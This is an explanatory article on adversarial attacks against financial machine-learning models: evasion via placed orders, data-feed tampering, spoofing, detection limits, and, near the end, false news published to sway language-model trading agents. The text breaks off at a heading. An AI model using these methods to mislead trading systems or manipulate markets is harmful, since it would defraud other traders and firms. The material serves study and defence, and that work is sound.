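# Attacks on machine learning in finance: how market inputs, attack costs, retraining and automated execution change the threat model

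## What an attack on a financial model involves

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine learning models err, and how to build models that resist such attacks. A model is a program that learns from data. A training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit past examples, and the owner then runs it on new cases. Early work in the field dealt with spam filters and malware scanners, and many of its best-known results concern image classifiers. Banks, lenders and trading firms use the same kinds of models to decide whether to let a payment through, grant a loan or buy a share. Someone who can cause the right mistake in one of these models may make money from it.

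### Three systems, from input to action

A price predictor estimates whether a share's price will rise or fall in the near future. It uses data from the exchange on recent trades and the order book, which lists waiting buy and sell orders by price and size. Software condenses this data into numbers such as the balance between buy and sell orders. The model turns these numbers into a probability, such as 0.58 that the price will rise in the next ten seconds. A separate trading program buys 100 shares if the probability is above 0.55, sells 100 if it is below 0.45, and otherwise waits. Its order reaches the exchange in a fraction of a second. If the program buys and the price then falls, the firm holds shares that are losing value.

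A card-fraud detector assesses each payment separately. When someone presents a card, the bank receives the amount, merchant, time and place, and adds what it knows about the account. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), says such systems look for anomalies in patterns of amounts, frequencies and counterparties. The model returns a fraud score, and the bank approves the payment, declines it, asks the customer for confirmation or alerts an investigator. The model learns from past payments, which the bank labels as fraud or not, largely according to whether the cardholder later disputed them.

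A credit scorer uses a loan application and the applicant's borrowing record to estimate the probability of default, or failure to repay. The lender compares the estimate with a cut-off and approves the application, refuses it or passes it to a loan officer. The lender may wait months or years to learn whether an approval was a mistake, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

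Most of the models are standard types. In 2025, the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks on credit scoring and fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that these banks mainly use models built from decision trees for both jobs, and neural networks mainly for fraud. Gradient boosting is a common choice for fraud detection, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). It adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it.

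### The vocabulary of attacks

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford. Without one, calling a model "secure" is meaningless, because any model fails against an attacker with enough access and money.

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, describes a case close to finance. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, whose face recognition several US states used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service in a $2.5 million unemployment-fraud scheme.

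A poisoning attack changes the data a model learns from so that the trained model makes mistakes. A fraud ring might open accounts and run odd-looking payments between them for months. Because nobody disputes the payments, the bank labels them as legitimate, and the next version of its fraud detector treats the pattern as normal.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model; researchers study this mainly as a worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe the model's outputs. Outsiders to a bank are usually much nearer the black-box end, and the outputs they see reveal little. A thief learns only whether a payment went through. An applicant gets a yes, a no or an interest rate. Someone trying to mislead a price predictor may see only anonymous orders on the exchange and have to guess which came from the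 target. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A researcher can easily send that many to an online image classifier, but a thief would struggle to, because each query is a payment attempt on a card that the bank can block.

One way around this is to train a surrogate model on similar data, work out a white-box attack against it, and try the result on the real target. An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was built on. This happens because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, but the attack is usually less effective on the second model. In Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an image classifier trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and 64%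 against weaker black-box and transfer attacks. Surrogates should be easier to build for price predictors than for fraud detectors, because anyone can buy exchange data, while banks keep card histories private.

### The textbook evasion problem

Most research on evasion starts from one optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the original input, written as a list of numbers.
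- δ (delta) is the perturbation, the change the attacker makes to the input.
- f is the model, so f(x + δ) is its output on the altered input.
- y is the correct answer.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, measured as a mathematical distance from x. One common choice, the max norm, is the largest change to any single number in the list.
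- ε (epsilon) is the norm bound, the largest size allowed.

In words: within a fixed distance of the original input, find the change that makes the model most wrong.

A toy price predictor has three inputs, each rescaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1: the balance of waiting buyers over sellers, the latest price change, and the balance of recent purchases over sales. The model multiplies them by the weights 2, −2 and 1, adds the results into a score, and converts the score into a probability of a rise with the standard logistic curve. For x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.05), the score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.25, which gives a probability of 0.56, so the trading program buys. If the price is about to rise, the model is right, and its loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome) is 0.58.

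Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. The best attack lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one, so δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). These changes reduce the score by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, to −0.25. The loss rises to 0.83, the probability falls to 0.44, and the program sells.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain why models with many inputs are so easy to fool. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the best attack moves the score by ε × m × n. The bound on each input, ε, stays fixed while the total grows with n, so hundreds of changes too small to notice add up to a large one. On a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% by changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a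 scale from 0 to 1.

A neural network has no such one-line solution, so the attacker has to search. The usual method, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each input, takes a small step that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that an attacker with white-box access seldom needs a more sophisticated method. They also used the search as a defence, by training the model on the worst inputs it found.

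Criminals may never solve the problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were adversarial, and their makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

### Four assumptions inside the formula

The norm bound comes from research on images, where Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes so that an altered image would still look the same to a person. Applying the formula to finance brings in four assumptions. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, identifies much the same four as gaps in general research.

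The attacker writes the input directly. With an image file that is realistic enough. A trader who wants to shift the balance of the order book has to place orders, which other people see and may trade against. A thief with a stolen card picks the amount and the shop but inherits the cardholder's spending history, and a loan applicant fills in the form but not the credit bureau's file. (An intruder inside the bank's own data systems could write the numbers at will, but that is an ordinary break-in and calls for ordinary computer security.)

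The size of a change to a financial model's input doesn't reliably indicate how hard the change is to make, so no single limit on size, ε, suits all of the following cases. Cutting a stolen-card payment from £900 to £90 is a large change but takes no effort, though the thief gives up nine-tenths of the takings. Turning a week-old account into a year-old one means waiting about a year or buying someone else's account. Doubling the stated income on a loan form takes no effort if nobody checks it, but requires a forged payslip if somebody does.

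How wrong it is to assume that the model stays fixed during an attack depends on how long the attack lasts. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops lets a model keep learning on its own after deployment, so a thief who tests a card and uses it the same afternoon probably does face a fixed model. A fraud ring that returns every month may face a detector retrained on the ring's earlier payments. An applicant who spends six months grooming a credit record could be scored by a new model at the end, and a trading firm may refit its predictor far more often than every six months.

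The formula also measures an attack's success by how much it raises the model's loss, L, although the harm depends on what happens after the model gives a wrong output. Lowering the fraud score of a stolen-card payment from 0.95 to 0.70 raises L, but a bank that declines everything above 0.50 still declines the payment. A misled price predictor costs its owner nothing if the trading program has already reached its position limit, but it costs a good deal if the program buys from the person who misled it. An undeserved loan approval hurts the lender when the money is paid out and not repaid. The usual loss functions also ignore amounts, so they count an error on a £5 payment the same as one on a £5,000 payment.

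### What does not count as an attack

Financial models often go wrong without being attacked, partly because of noise, the random variation in any input. In the toy predictor, pushing each input up or down by 0.1 at random gives eight possible combinations, and only one of them turns the purchase into a sale. Over many tries the pushes cancel out. The gap between the effects of aimed and random changes widens as inputs are added. With 300 inputs of similar weight instead of three, an aimed change moves the score a hundred times as far, but a typical random one moves it only ten times as far. For the same reason, a model that performs well despite noise may still have no defence against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image classifier on randomly disturbed pictures, and it still got 86% to 90% of the attacked images wrong, compared with 89% without special training. Training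 on aimed perturbations reduced that error rate to 18%.

A model can also fail without being attacked, because the market has changed since it was trained. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Black-box model risk in finance* that markets react to what people do in them and follow no universal laws, so a model trained on a calm period, or under old regulations, may no longer describe the market.

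Competition is harder to distinguish from an attack, because competitors do want the predictor's owner to lose. A fund that buys a million shares because it thinks they are underpriced will move the order book and may well mislead every predictor that uses it. The fund may even split the purchase into small orders to avoid notice, but it wants every order to fill. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, to give a false picture of supply or demand. The data don't show that intent. Honest traders also cancel orders when prices move or they change their minds, so a single cancelled order is very weak evidence of spoofing.

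Customers also adapt. Suppose they learn that a lender lowers the scores of people who use most of their credit-card limit. One applicant pays off the card. Another borrows from a friend to clear the balance for the day the card company reports it, then runs it up again the next morning. Both make the same change to x, but the formula also requires y to stay fixed, which is true only for the second applicant, who is as likely to default as before. The first has probably become a better risk, so the higher score is correct and there was no attack. Plenty of real applicants fall between these two, and a lender can seldom tell from the file which kind it has. The formula is also hard to apply in a market, where a large enough order can change the price being forecast, and so change y along with x.

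### How far finance runs without a person in 2026

Whether a wrong output causes a loss depends a good deal on whether somebody checks it before money moves. The fullest recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warn that the samples differ. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, about 80% have deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Agents act within preset rules at 46% of these firms, need human approval for certain steps at 22%, and have broad autonomy at 2%. At most 9% use agents, or expect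 to in the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting.

These numbers probably understate how much is automated. A fixed program may not count as an agent, whether it buys whenever a predictor's output passes 0.55 or declines payments above a certain fraud score. The regulators' previous survey, in 2024, covered all uses of AI. The Stack, a technology publication, reported that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making and about 2% were fully autonomous.

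The ECB's workshops offer more detail on fraud control and lending, though Singh and colleagues say the sample should not be taken to represent the whole sector. Fraud models at these banks run in real time and raise alerts, which investigators follow up. Credit models mostly support a human decision, but approval of small retail loans is "sometimes" automated according to the ECB's summary and "often" according to a later slide in the same document. Banks also disagree about what keeping a human in the loop means, and at some it means only that a member of staff will explain the credit decision to a customer who asks.

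## Changing a model's input by placing orders

Outsiders can place orders to change the data that an exchange sends to a price predictor, because the exchange publishes their orders along with everyone else's. They can't edit the data directly. This makes the order book a market-mediated input, which is a model input that an outsider can change only by acting in a market or on its public information, where others see the action and can respond.

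In the textbook evasion problem, the attacker picks a perturbation δ and the model receives x + δ. With an order book, the attacker picks orders, and the model receives

x′ = φ(B(a, b))

- a is the attacker's orders and cancellations.
- b is everyone else's orders and cancellations, some of which may be reactions to a.
- B is the exchange's matching rules, which turn all these orders into one book.
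- φ (phi) is the software that condenses the book into the model's input.

The attacker controls only a. The rules in B are public and an outsider may be able to guess φ, but b comes from other people, who make their own decisions. It is also easier to add orders to the book than to remove other people's. A trader can add 200 shares to the sell side at will, but can remove 200 shares that somebody else is offering only by buying them.

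Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, argue that changing a model's input by placing orders is more like editing an image file than putting stickers on a stop sign. Someone editing a file sets the exact pixels the model receives, whereas a car's camera photographs the stickers from an unknown angle and in unknown light. The exchange sends the same figures to every subscriber, so an order for 200 shares arrives in the victim's data as 200 shares. The comparison holds for transmission, but an order, unlike a sticker, may not stay in place. Another trader can fill it within milliseconds, which commits the attacker to the trade. The price can also move away, leaving an order placed near the best price too far from it for the model to count.

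### The order book and its average price

The best bid in an order book is the highest price at which somebody is waiting to buy, and the best offer is the lowest at which somebody is waiting to sell. A trade happens when a new order meets the best price on the other side. Orders waiting at the same price are usually filled earliest first.

An order book with ten prices on each side contains 40 constantly changing numbers, because each price comes with a number of shares. One way to condense them is the size-weighted average price, which is the average of all the prices on both sides, weighted by the number of shares waiting at each. If buyers want 1,000 shares at $9.99 and sellers offer 1,000 at $10.01, the average is $10.00. If a trader then offers another 200 shares at $10.01, the order ties up $2,002 and raises the average to (1,000 × 9.99 + 1,200 × 10.01) / 2,200, or about $10.0009.

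The average has gone up even though more shares are for sale, because the new shares are offered above the old average. A person might take the extra supply as a sign that the price will fall. A model has no such rule built in and learns from past data what usually follows a rise in the average.

Larger orders have less effect per share. Moving the average by half a cent takes 2,000 extra shares, worth $20,020, and no quantity at $10.01 can lift it above $10.01. Ordinary trading can also outweigh the attacker's effect. If someone buys 600 of the 1,200 shares on offer, the average drops to $9.9975, a fall nearly four times as large as the rise caused by the 200-share order.

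### An attack on recorded order books

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. They kept only the first hour of each day, when trading is busiest, and for each stock they trained on 16 days and tested on four. Each model received 6,000 size-weighted averages, taken every hundredth of a second for one minute, and predicted whether the next ten seconds would bring a rise, a fall or no significant change.

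They trained three types of model on each stock. The linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the 6,000 numbers. The feed-forward neural network has four layers of 8,000 units each. The LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps.

The attack solves a modified version of the textbook problem:

maximise L(f(SWA(x + p(a))), y) over a, subject to C(a) ≤ $100,000

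Here x is the recorded order book, SWA is the size-weighted average, and a is the attacker's orders, in whole numbers of shares. C(a) is the capital required, which is the total dollar value of those orders.

The propagation function, p, calculates how long each order would have stayed in the book. It adds an order to every later snapshot that includes the order's price, until the recording shows a trade at that price. It then treats the order as filled and removes it. A real exchange would normally fill older orders first, so some of these orders would have waited longer. Goldblum and colleagues wrote p so that a computer could calculate how each extra share affects the loss, which let them search for good orders step by step, much as researchers do with images.

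Such an attack can be measured by the capital it requires, its relative size or its cost. In the example above, the order for 200 shares requires $2,002 of capital. Its relative size, the attacker's shares as a percentage of those in the book, is about 10%. Its cost is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute. That is zero if nobody takes the order, and $10 if somebody does and the price then rises five cents above the sale price. In the experiments, the average cost was below $1, excluding trading fees, because few orders filled within a minute and prices rose about as often as they fell. Goldblum and colleagues therefore limited the attacker's capital rather than the cost.

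The table gives each model's accuracy without an attack, the change in percentage points under random and aimed orders, and the average capital used in the aimed attacks that worked. Every random attack had a budget above $2 million.

| Stock | Model | Accuracy | Random orders | Aimed orders | Capital, aimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Feed-forward | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
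| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Feed-forward | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Feed-forward | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

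On Ford stock, aimed orders worth about $24,000, which made up 0.4% of the shares in the order book, lowered the feed-forward network's score by 29 points. They turned four out of five of its correct predictions into wrong ones. Random orders with more than 80 times the budget lowered the score by three points.

The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing among three roughly equal classes. Goldblum and colleagues chose simple models as a test bed, and they note that profitable predictors typically beat a baseline by only a few points. But a model this weak probably gives the three classes similar probabilities much of the time, so a small change to its input is enough to change its prediction. The same attack might have less effect on a model that had found a stronger pattern.

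The attack barely worked on Nvidia. An Nvidia share cost about $180 at the time, against $9 for Ford, and Nvidia's trading volume was about a fifth of Ford's. The attacker can add only whole shares, so the average moves in coarse steps, and rounding spoils the finely tuned order sizes that the search finds. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that predictors for such stocks are generally more robust, at least when they use this kind of average. A search method designed for whole numbers might work better.

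### Attacking without knowing the future

An attacker could not have carried out these attacks in a live market. The search had access to data from the whole minute, so it could choose the first orders based on what happened at the end. It also had access to the correct answer and full knowledge of the model.

A universal perturbation is a single change, worked out in advance, that should fool a model when added to almost any input, so the attacker does not need to know future inputs. Goldblum and colleagues computed one sequence of orders from many past minutes of Ford data, with positions set relative to the best price instead of in dollars, and added it to minutes from the test days. This time the aim was to make the model give a prediction chosen by the attacker. They counted successes only among minutes that the model had classified correctly and that did not already belong to the attacker's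 chosen class.

A sequence computed on the feed-forward network, with orders amounting to 0.8% of the book, fooled that network 36% of the time, the LSTM 40% of the time and the linear model only 12% of the time. A sequence computed on the linear model fooled all three less often, at 10% for the linear model itself, 24% for the feed-forward network and 31% for the LSTM. The attack therefore transfers between models, so an attacker may not need to know the victim's model. The transfer results also cast doubt on the LSTM's apparent robustness in the table. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's gradients are a poor guide for the search, which then misses weaknesses that an attack computed on another model can exploit.

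Keeping the orders small made the attack less effective. Without a penalty on relative size, one sequence of orders fooled a model on 157 of 341 minutes and made up 3.8% of the order book. With the penalty, it fooled the model on 123 minutes and made up 0.9% of the book.

These experiments all used recorded market data. The propagation function accounts for the attacker's orders being filled, but other traders in a recording can't respond by cancelling orders, raising bids or selling to the attacker. The experiments show that the models are sensitive to small, well-chosen changes in the book, but provide much less evidence about whether a trader could produce those changes on a live exchange.

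### The same orders, a different distance

How much an order changes a model's input also depends on φ, the software between the order book and the model. The size-weighted average gives a one-share order almost no weight. Many other predictors receive a list of the best occupied prices with the number of shares at each. A tiny order can change this list a great deal, because an order at a previously empty price adds an entry and shifts every entry behind it down one place.

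*Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an invented order book around $10. Four one-share orders, worth about $40 in total, move the list of 20 numbers by nearly 400, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes in all the numbers. If the input instead has a fixed place for every possible price, occupied or not, the same orders move it by 4.

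They then tested the effect on data from five Helsinki stocks by filling empty prices on both sides of the book with orders of the smallest allowed size, without tailoring the orders to any model. The accuracy of DeepLOB, a neural network designed for the list format, fell from 77.30% to 51.35%. An LSTM's accuracy fell from 70.74% to 57.79% when its input was in the list format, but stayed at about 75% when the input used fixed places.

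A norm bound of 10 would therefore rule out these four orders for one model and allow them for the other. The results also suggest changing the input format as a defence, since this protected the LSTM and made it more accurate.

### Altering the data feed instead of the market

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) reports much higher success rates, but its attacker places no orders. The attacker is a dishonest broker, someone who has broken into the broker's systems, or an intruder on the connection between the broker and a trading program. In each case, the attacker adds numbers to the price data on their way to the victim, without changing the exchange's own prices.

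The data are one-minute prices and volumes for companies in the S&P 500 index, from September 2017 to February 2018. Software condensed each 25-minute stretch into 17 numbers, and three neural networks of different designs used these to predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. They were right 66% to 68% of the time on test data. For each stock and model, Nehemya and colleagues used 120 examples from three days in January to compute one universal perturbation, intended to make the model always predict a rise. They tested it on six later weeks, using 100 rises and 100 falls from each week.

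When their inputs were perturbed, the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average across five large stocks, although only half the test cases were rises. Random changes of the same size shifted the rate of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points. The perturbations were 0.02% to 0.03% of the share price, or 3.6 cents for a group of stocks with an average price of $141.

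Perturbations computed on one network worked on the other two 93% to 95% of the time for IBM and Apple. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the three networks using the same software to prepare their inputs. Rival firms with their own software might be less exposed. The attack weakened as the weeks passed and was least effective in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply.

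This attacker can write the order book's numbers almost as freely as someone editing an image file, so the book is not a market-mediated input for them. To produce the same data through the market, a trader would have to get other people to trade Apple shares at slightly different prices, minute after minute. For a related reason, Nehemya and colleagues argue that the order-based attack of Goldblum and colleagues suits only thinly traded stocks, because in a busy one the book may have changed completely by the time the attacker's orders are in place. Goldblum and colleagues had more success with the busier stocks, but they used recorded data with no delay between choosing an order and placing it, so they didn't test this objection.

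The two types of attack also need different defences. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors to spot altered data, but one missed it and the other raised too many false alarms. Training a predictor on altered examples cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Their simplest suggestion was to buy data from several brokers and look for differences, which could expose a tampered feed but not misleading orders, because those orders really are in the book and every broker would report them.

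### When other traders respond

Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, put an adversarial trader into a simulated market where the other participants react. The market has 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell and hopes to earn the difference between the two prices. The market maker shifts its prices according to the balance of the order book. The adversary can't inspect that rule, so it trains a surrogate model on the public book and calculates which changes to the book would make the surrogate wrong. Some of those changes are impossible, such as reducing the number of shares other people have on offer. The adversary ignores some of the impossible changes and approximates the rest with small orders.

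The adversary reduced the market maker's average profit to 67% of its normal level, and a trader who placed similar orders at random reduced it to 71%. In the recordings of Ford's order book, aimed orders had about nine times as much effect on the feed-forward network as random ones. In the simulation, aimed orders had little advantage over random ones, and the adversary lost money on average. The simulation is crude, and a better adversary might do more damage. Still, an attack can lose much of its strength when the calculated perturbation has to be turned into orders that a trader can actually place.

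Spoofing is a simpler way to mislead people who use the order book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) studies it in a more detailed simulation of a market with either 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each trader gets a rough private estimate of what a share is worth. Some trade on that estimate alone, while others also learn from the order book which prices are likely to be accepted. A spoofer keeps a large buy order in the book to suggest strong demand. The researchers ran 20,000 pairs of simulations in each setting. The two simulations in a pair were identical except for the spoofing, so any difference in price came from the false orders and people's reactions to them.

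Prices rose in every setting once the spoofing began. Traders who learned from the order book paid more, and when they were in the majority, they tended to reinforce one another's mistake because each new high bid looked like more evidence of demand. When most traders ignored the book, their orders pulled prices back and the effect of spoofing shrank. The effect also tended to fade later in the session as all traders' own estimates improved. With 28 traders, the learners together lost an average of 184 units of trading gains, about 1% of the maximum possible for the whole market, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19.

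A fixed model keeps using the order book until its owner changes it. To allow for this kind of change, Wang and colleagues let the traders choose their strategies again, knowing that a spoofer was present. Fewer traders then used the order book, which made the market less vulnerable. It was still not safe, because in most settings some traders kept using the order book, which remained useful despite the false orders.

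The assumption that the simulated spoofer reacts instantly to every change favours the attacker, because it means nobody ever trades against the false orders. A real spoofer risks ending up with the shares.

In other simulations, the effect of spoofing depended on the size of the false orders and the number of other orders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulates a market with 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones who predict prices from the balance of the order book. Spoofing harmed those ten, but they responded less to smaller false orders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found spoofing much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in simulated markets with high liquidity, where it is easy to trade without moving the price. Wang and colleagues likewise found that spoofing raised prices more with 28 traders than with 65.

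An attack can succeed without a wrong prediction. For example, a false buy order may lead a model to predict a price rise. The model's owner and other firms then buy, and the price rises for the next ten seconds. The model's prediction loss is low because the price did rise, but its owner has bought at an inflated price.

### Honest orders, spoofs and real trades

A pension fund offers 50,000 shares for sale because it needs cash. A spoofer offers the same number but cancels the order before anyone can buy. A third trader sells 50,000 shares, hoping that predictors will forecast a further fall and their owners will sell too, so that the trader can buy the shares back at a lower price. All three change a market-mediated input, because the definition covers how the input changes, regardless of the trader's intent. That intent does determine whether the order is an attack.

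The fund wanted to sell, so its order is ordinary trading even if it misleads a model. The spoofer is the clearest attacker of the three because it placed its order only to mislead.

The seller who plans to buy back is harder to classify. The order is genuine, since the seller gave up 50,000 shares and accepted the risk that the price would rise. But its purpose was to mislead, so under the threat model this is an evasion attack that uses a genuine trade. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) shows that a program can find strategies of this general kind by itself. Its learning agent had to start and finish with no shares, so it could profit only from the way its own trades moved the price. When price swings were moderate, the agent found profitable strategies without being given the formula that linked trades to prices. When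 swings were large, neither the agent nor a method that used the formula could find any. The simulation contains no other traders to deceive, so it shows that such trades can be profitable under one assumed price rule, but not that they would mislead real predictors.

Intent is hardest to judge when a program chooses the orders. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argue that trading algorithms can learn to manipulate the order book without anyone intending it. Each order looks harmless, and only a particular sequence of orders is manipulative. They also find that conditions on Nasdaq favour this kind of learning. This is not an attack as defined here, because nobody set out to make a model err, but the firms on the other side of the trades would lose just as much.

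An order can also be adversarial in the technical sense without being a spoof. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) describes orders designed to exploit a neural network that simulates a market. The researchers argue that this is not market manipulation, because every order had a reasonable chance of trading and they never cancelled one simply to stop it from trading.

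### The ban on spoofing and what it does to attackers

The United States banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) quote its definition of spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". They also describe layering, a similar illegal practice in which a trader places many orders on one side of the book to move the price. The ban applies only when a trader places an order intending to cancel it, so it does not cover a seller who misleads others through real trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's broader definition of manipulation, cited by Wang and colleagues, might cover that seller because it includes deceiving investors by "artificially affecting the price of securities".

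In the best-known case, Navinder Singh Sarao allegedly used a program to place orders worth about $200 million before the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within a short time. He allegedly replaced or modified the orders 19,000 times before cancelling them. Almost five years later, in April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged him with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. The US futures regulator held Sarao responsible for significant imbalances in the order book, though later research has questioned whether his orders caused the crash.

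Enforcement is difficult partly because traders cancel so many orders. In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, and the median order lifetime was less than a second. Detectors also have few confirmed cases to learn from, and manipulators can change their methods once they know what investigators look for.

Researchers have tried to work around the shortage of confirmed spoofing cases. Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, use a simple algorithm to label suspicious stretches of order-book data and train a neural network on those labels. An expert reviews some of the cases it flags, and the system then ranks new ones by their similarity to those the expert has judged. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) uses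 data from cryptocurrency exchanges. A neural network estimates how each new order will affect the price, based partly on its size and its distance from the best price, and the researchers then calculate whether a spoofer could have profited from it. By this test, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. The test does not show whether those orders were meant to deceive, since an honest order of the same size at the same distance from the best price would have the same effect.

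False alarms are a problem even in a simulation where the researchers know who is honest. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that caught every manipulative session in their test but also flagged 15% of an honest large market maker's sessions. If one large market maker in a hundred were manipulating prices, a detector with those rates would produce about 15 false alarms for every true one.

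Detection limits what an attacker can do even when it is imperfect. Goldblum and colleagues use relative size as a rough proxy for visibility and suggest that optimised orders may be harder to spot than a human spoofer's, but they didn't test this against any surveillance system. Someone watching the public book might well miss an extra 0.4% of shares, but investigators can look at individual accounts. Wang and colleagues describe research on the Korea Exchange that used complete records of identified accounts and found investors trying to unbalance the book with orders that had little chance of trading. A universal perturbation could be especially easy to detect this way because the attacker repeats the same sequence of orders. Varying the sequence would make the attack harder to recognise but probably less effective.

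Exchanges can also make spoofing less effective without identifying spoofers. Wang and colleagues simulated a market that hides the best few prices on each side of the order book. This greatly reduced the effect of false orders on prices, and trying to uncover the hidden prices was generally not worth the spoofer's effort and risk. Hiding prices also deprives honest traders of information. Learning from the book generally remained worthwhile with one or two price levels hidden, but with four hidden, far fewer traders learned from it in some settings.

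## Changing a model's input through news and public posts

On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Other people publish false reports for profit. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a false report about Farmland Partners; the people behind it had already bet that the company's share price would fall.

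News reports and public posts are market-mediated inputs, like the order book, and a company can respond to a false one by issuing a denial. But a false post costs almost nothing to publish, unlike a false order, which ties up money and may leave the trader with unwanted shares if somebody fills it.

### How a headline becomes a trade

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text and can summarise, classify and answer questions about new text. In some trading systems, the language model only scores the news, and fixed rules choose the trades. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a system of this kind. For each headline, a language model identifies the company and gives a sentiment score from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The system averages each company's scores over the day and then over the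 past seven days. It combines this average with the output of a separate price predictor:

signal = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × average sentiment

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The system buys if the signal is above a threshold, bets on a fall if the signal is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash.

In other systems, a language model reads both the prices and the news and chooses the trade itself. Wang and Saxena write such a trading agent as a function π(m, x), where m is the market data and x is the text. Its output is an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. An attacker publishes a false item, hoping that adding it to x will change the output.

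An attacker who can publish in a source that a trading system reads can change the model's input without access to the model or its owner's computers. Some systems don't read any source where an attacker can publish. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance practitioners, and 19 said it was at least somewhat common in their industry to use AI to trade on news. But 16 said data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news for their models. A false post on X or Reddit is less likely to reach a system that reads only a provider's feed.

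Private investors may be more exposed than the large banks and funds that don't let AI decide trades. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood began a trial in 2026 that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts to trade shares. Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also introduced AI agents. In its announcement, Interactive Brokers describes its product as "controlled by the client", so it may leave more decisions to the customer than Robinhood's.

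### Instructions and false evidence

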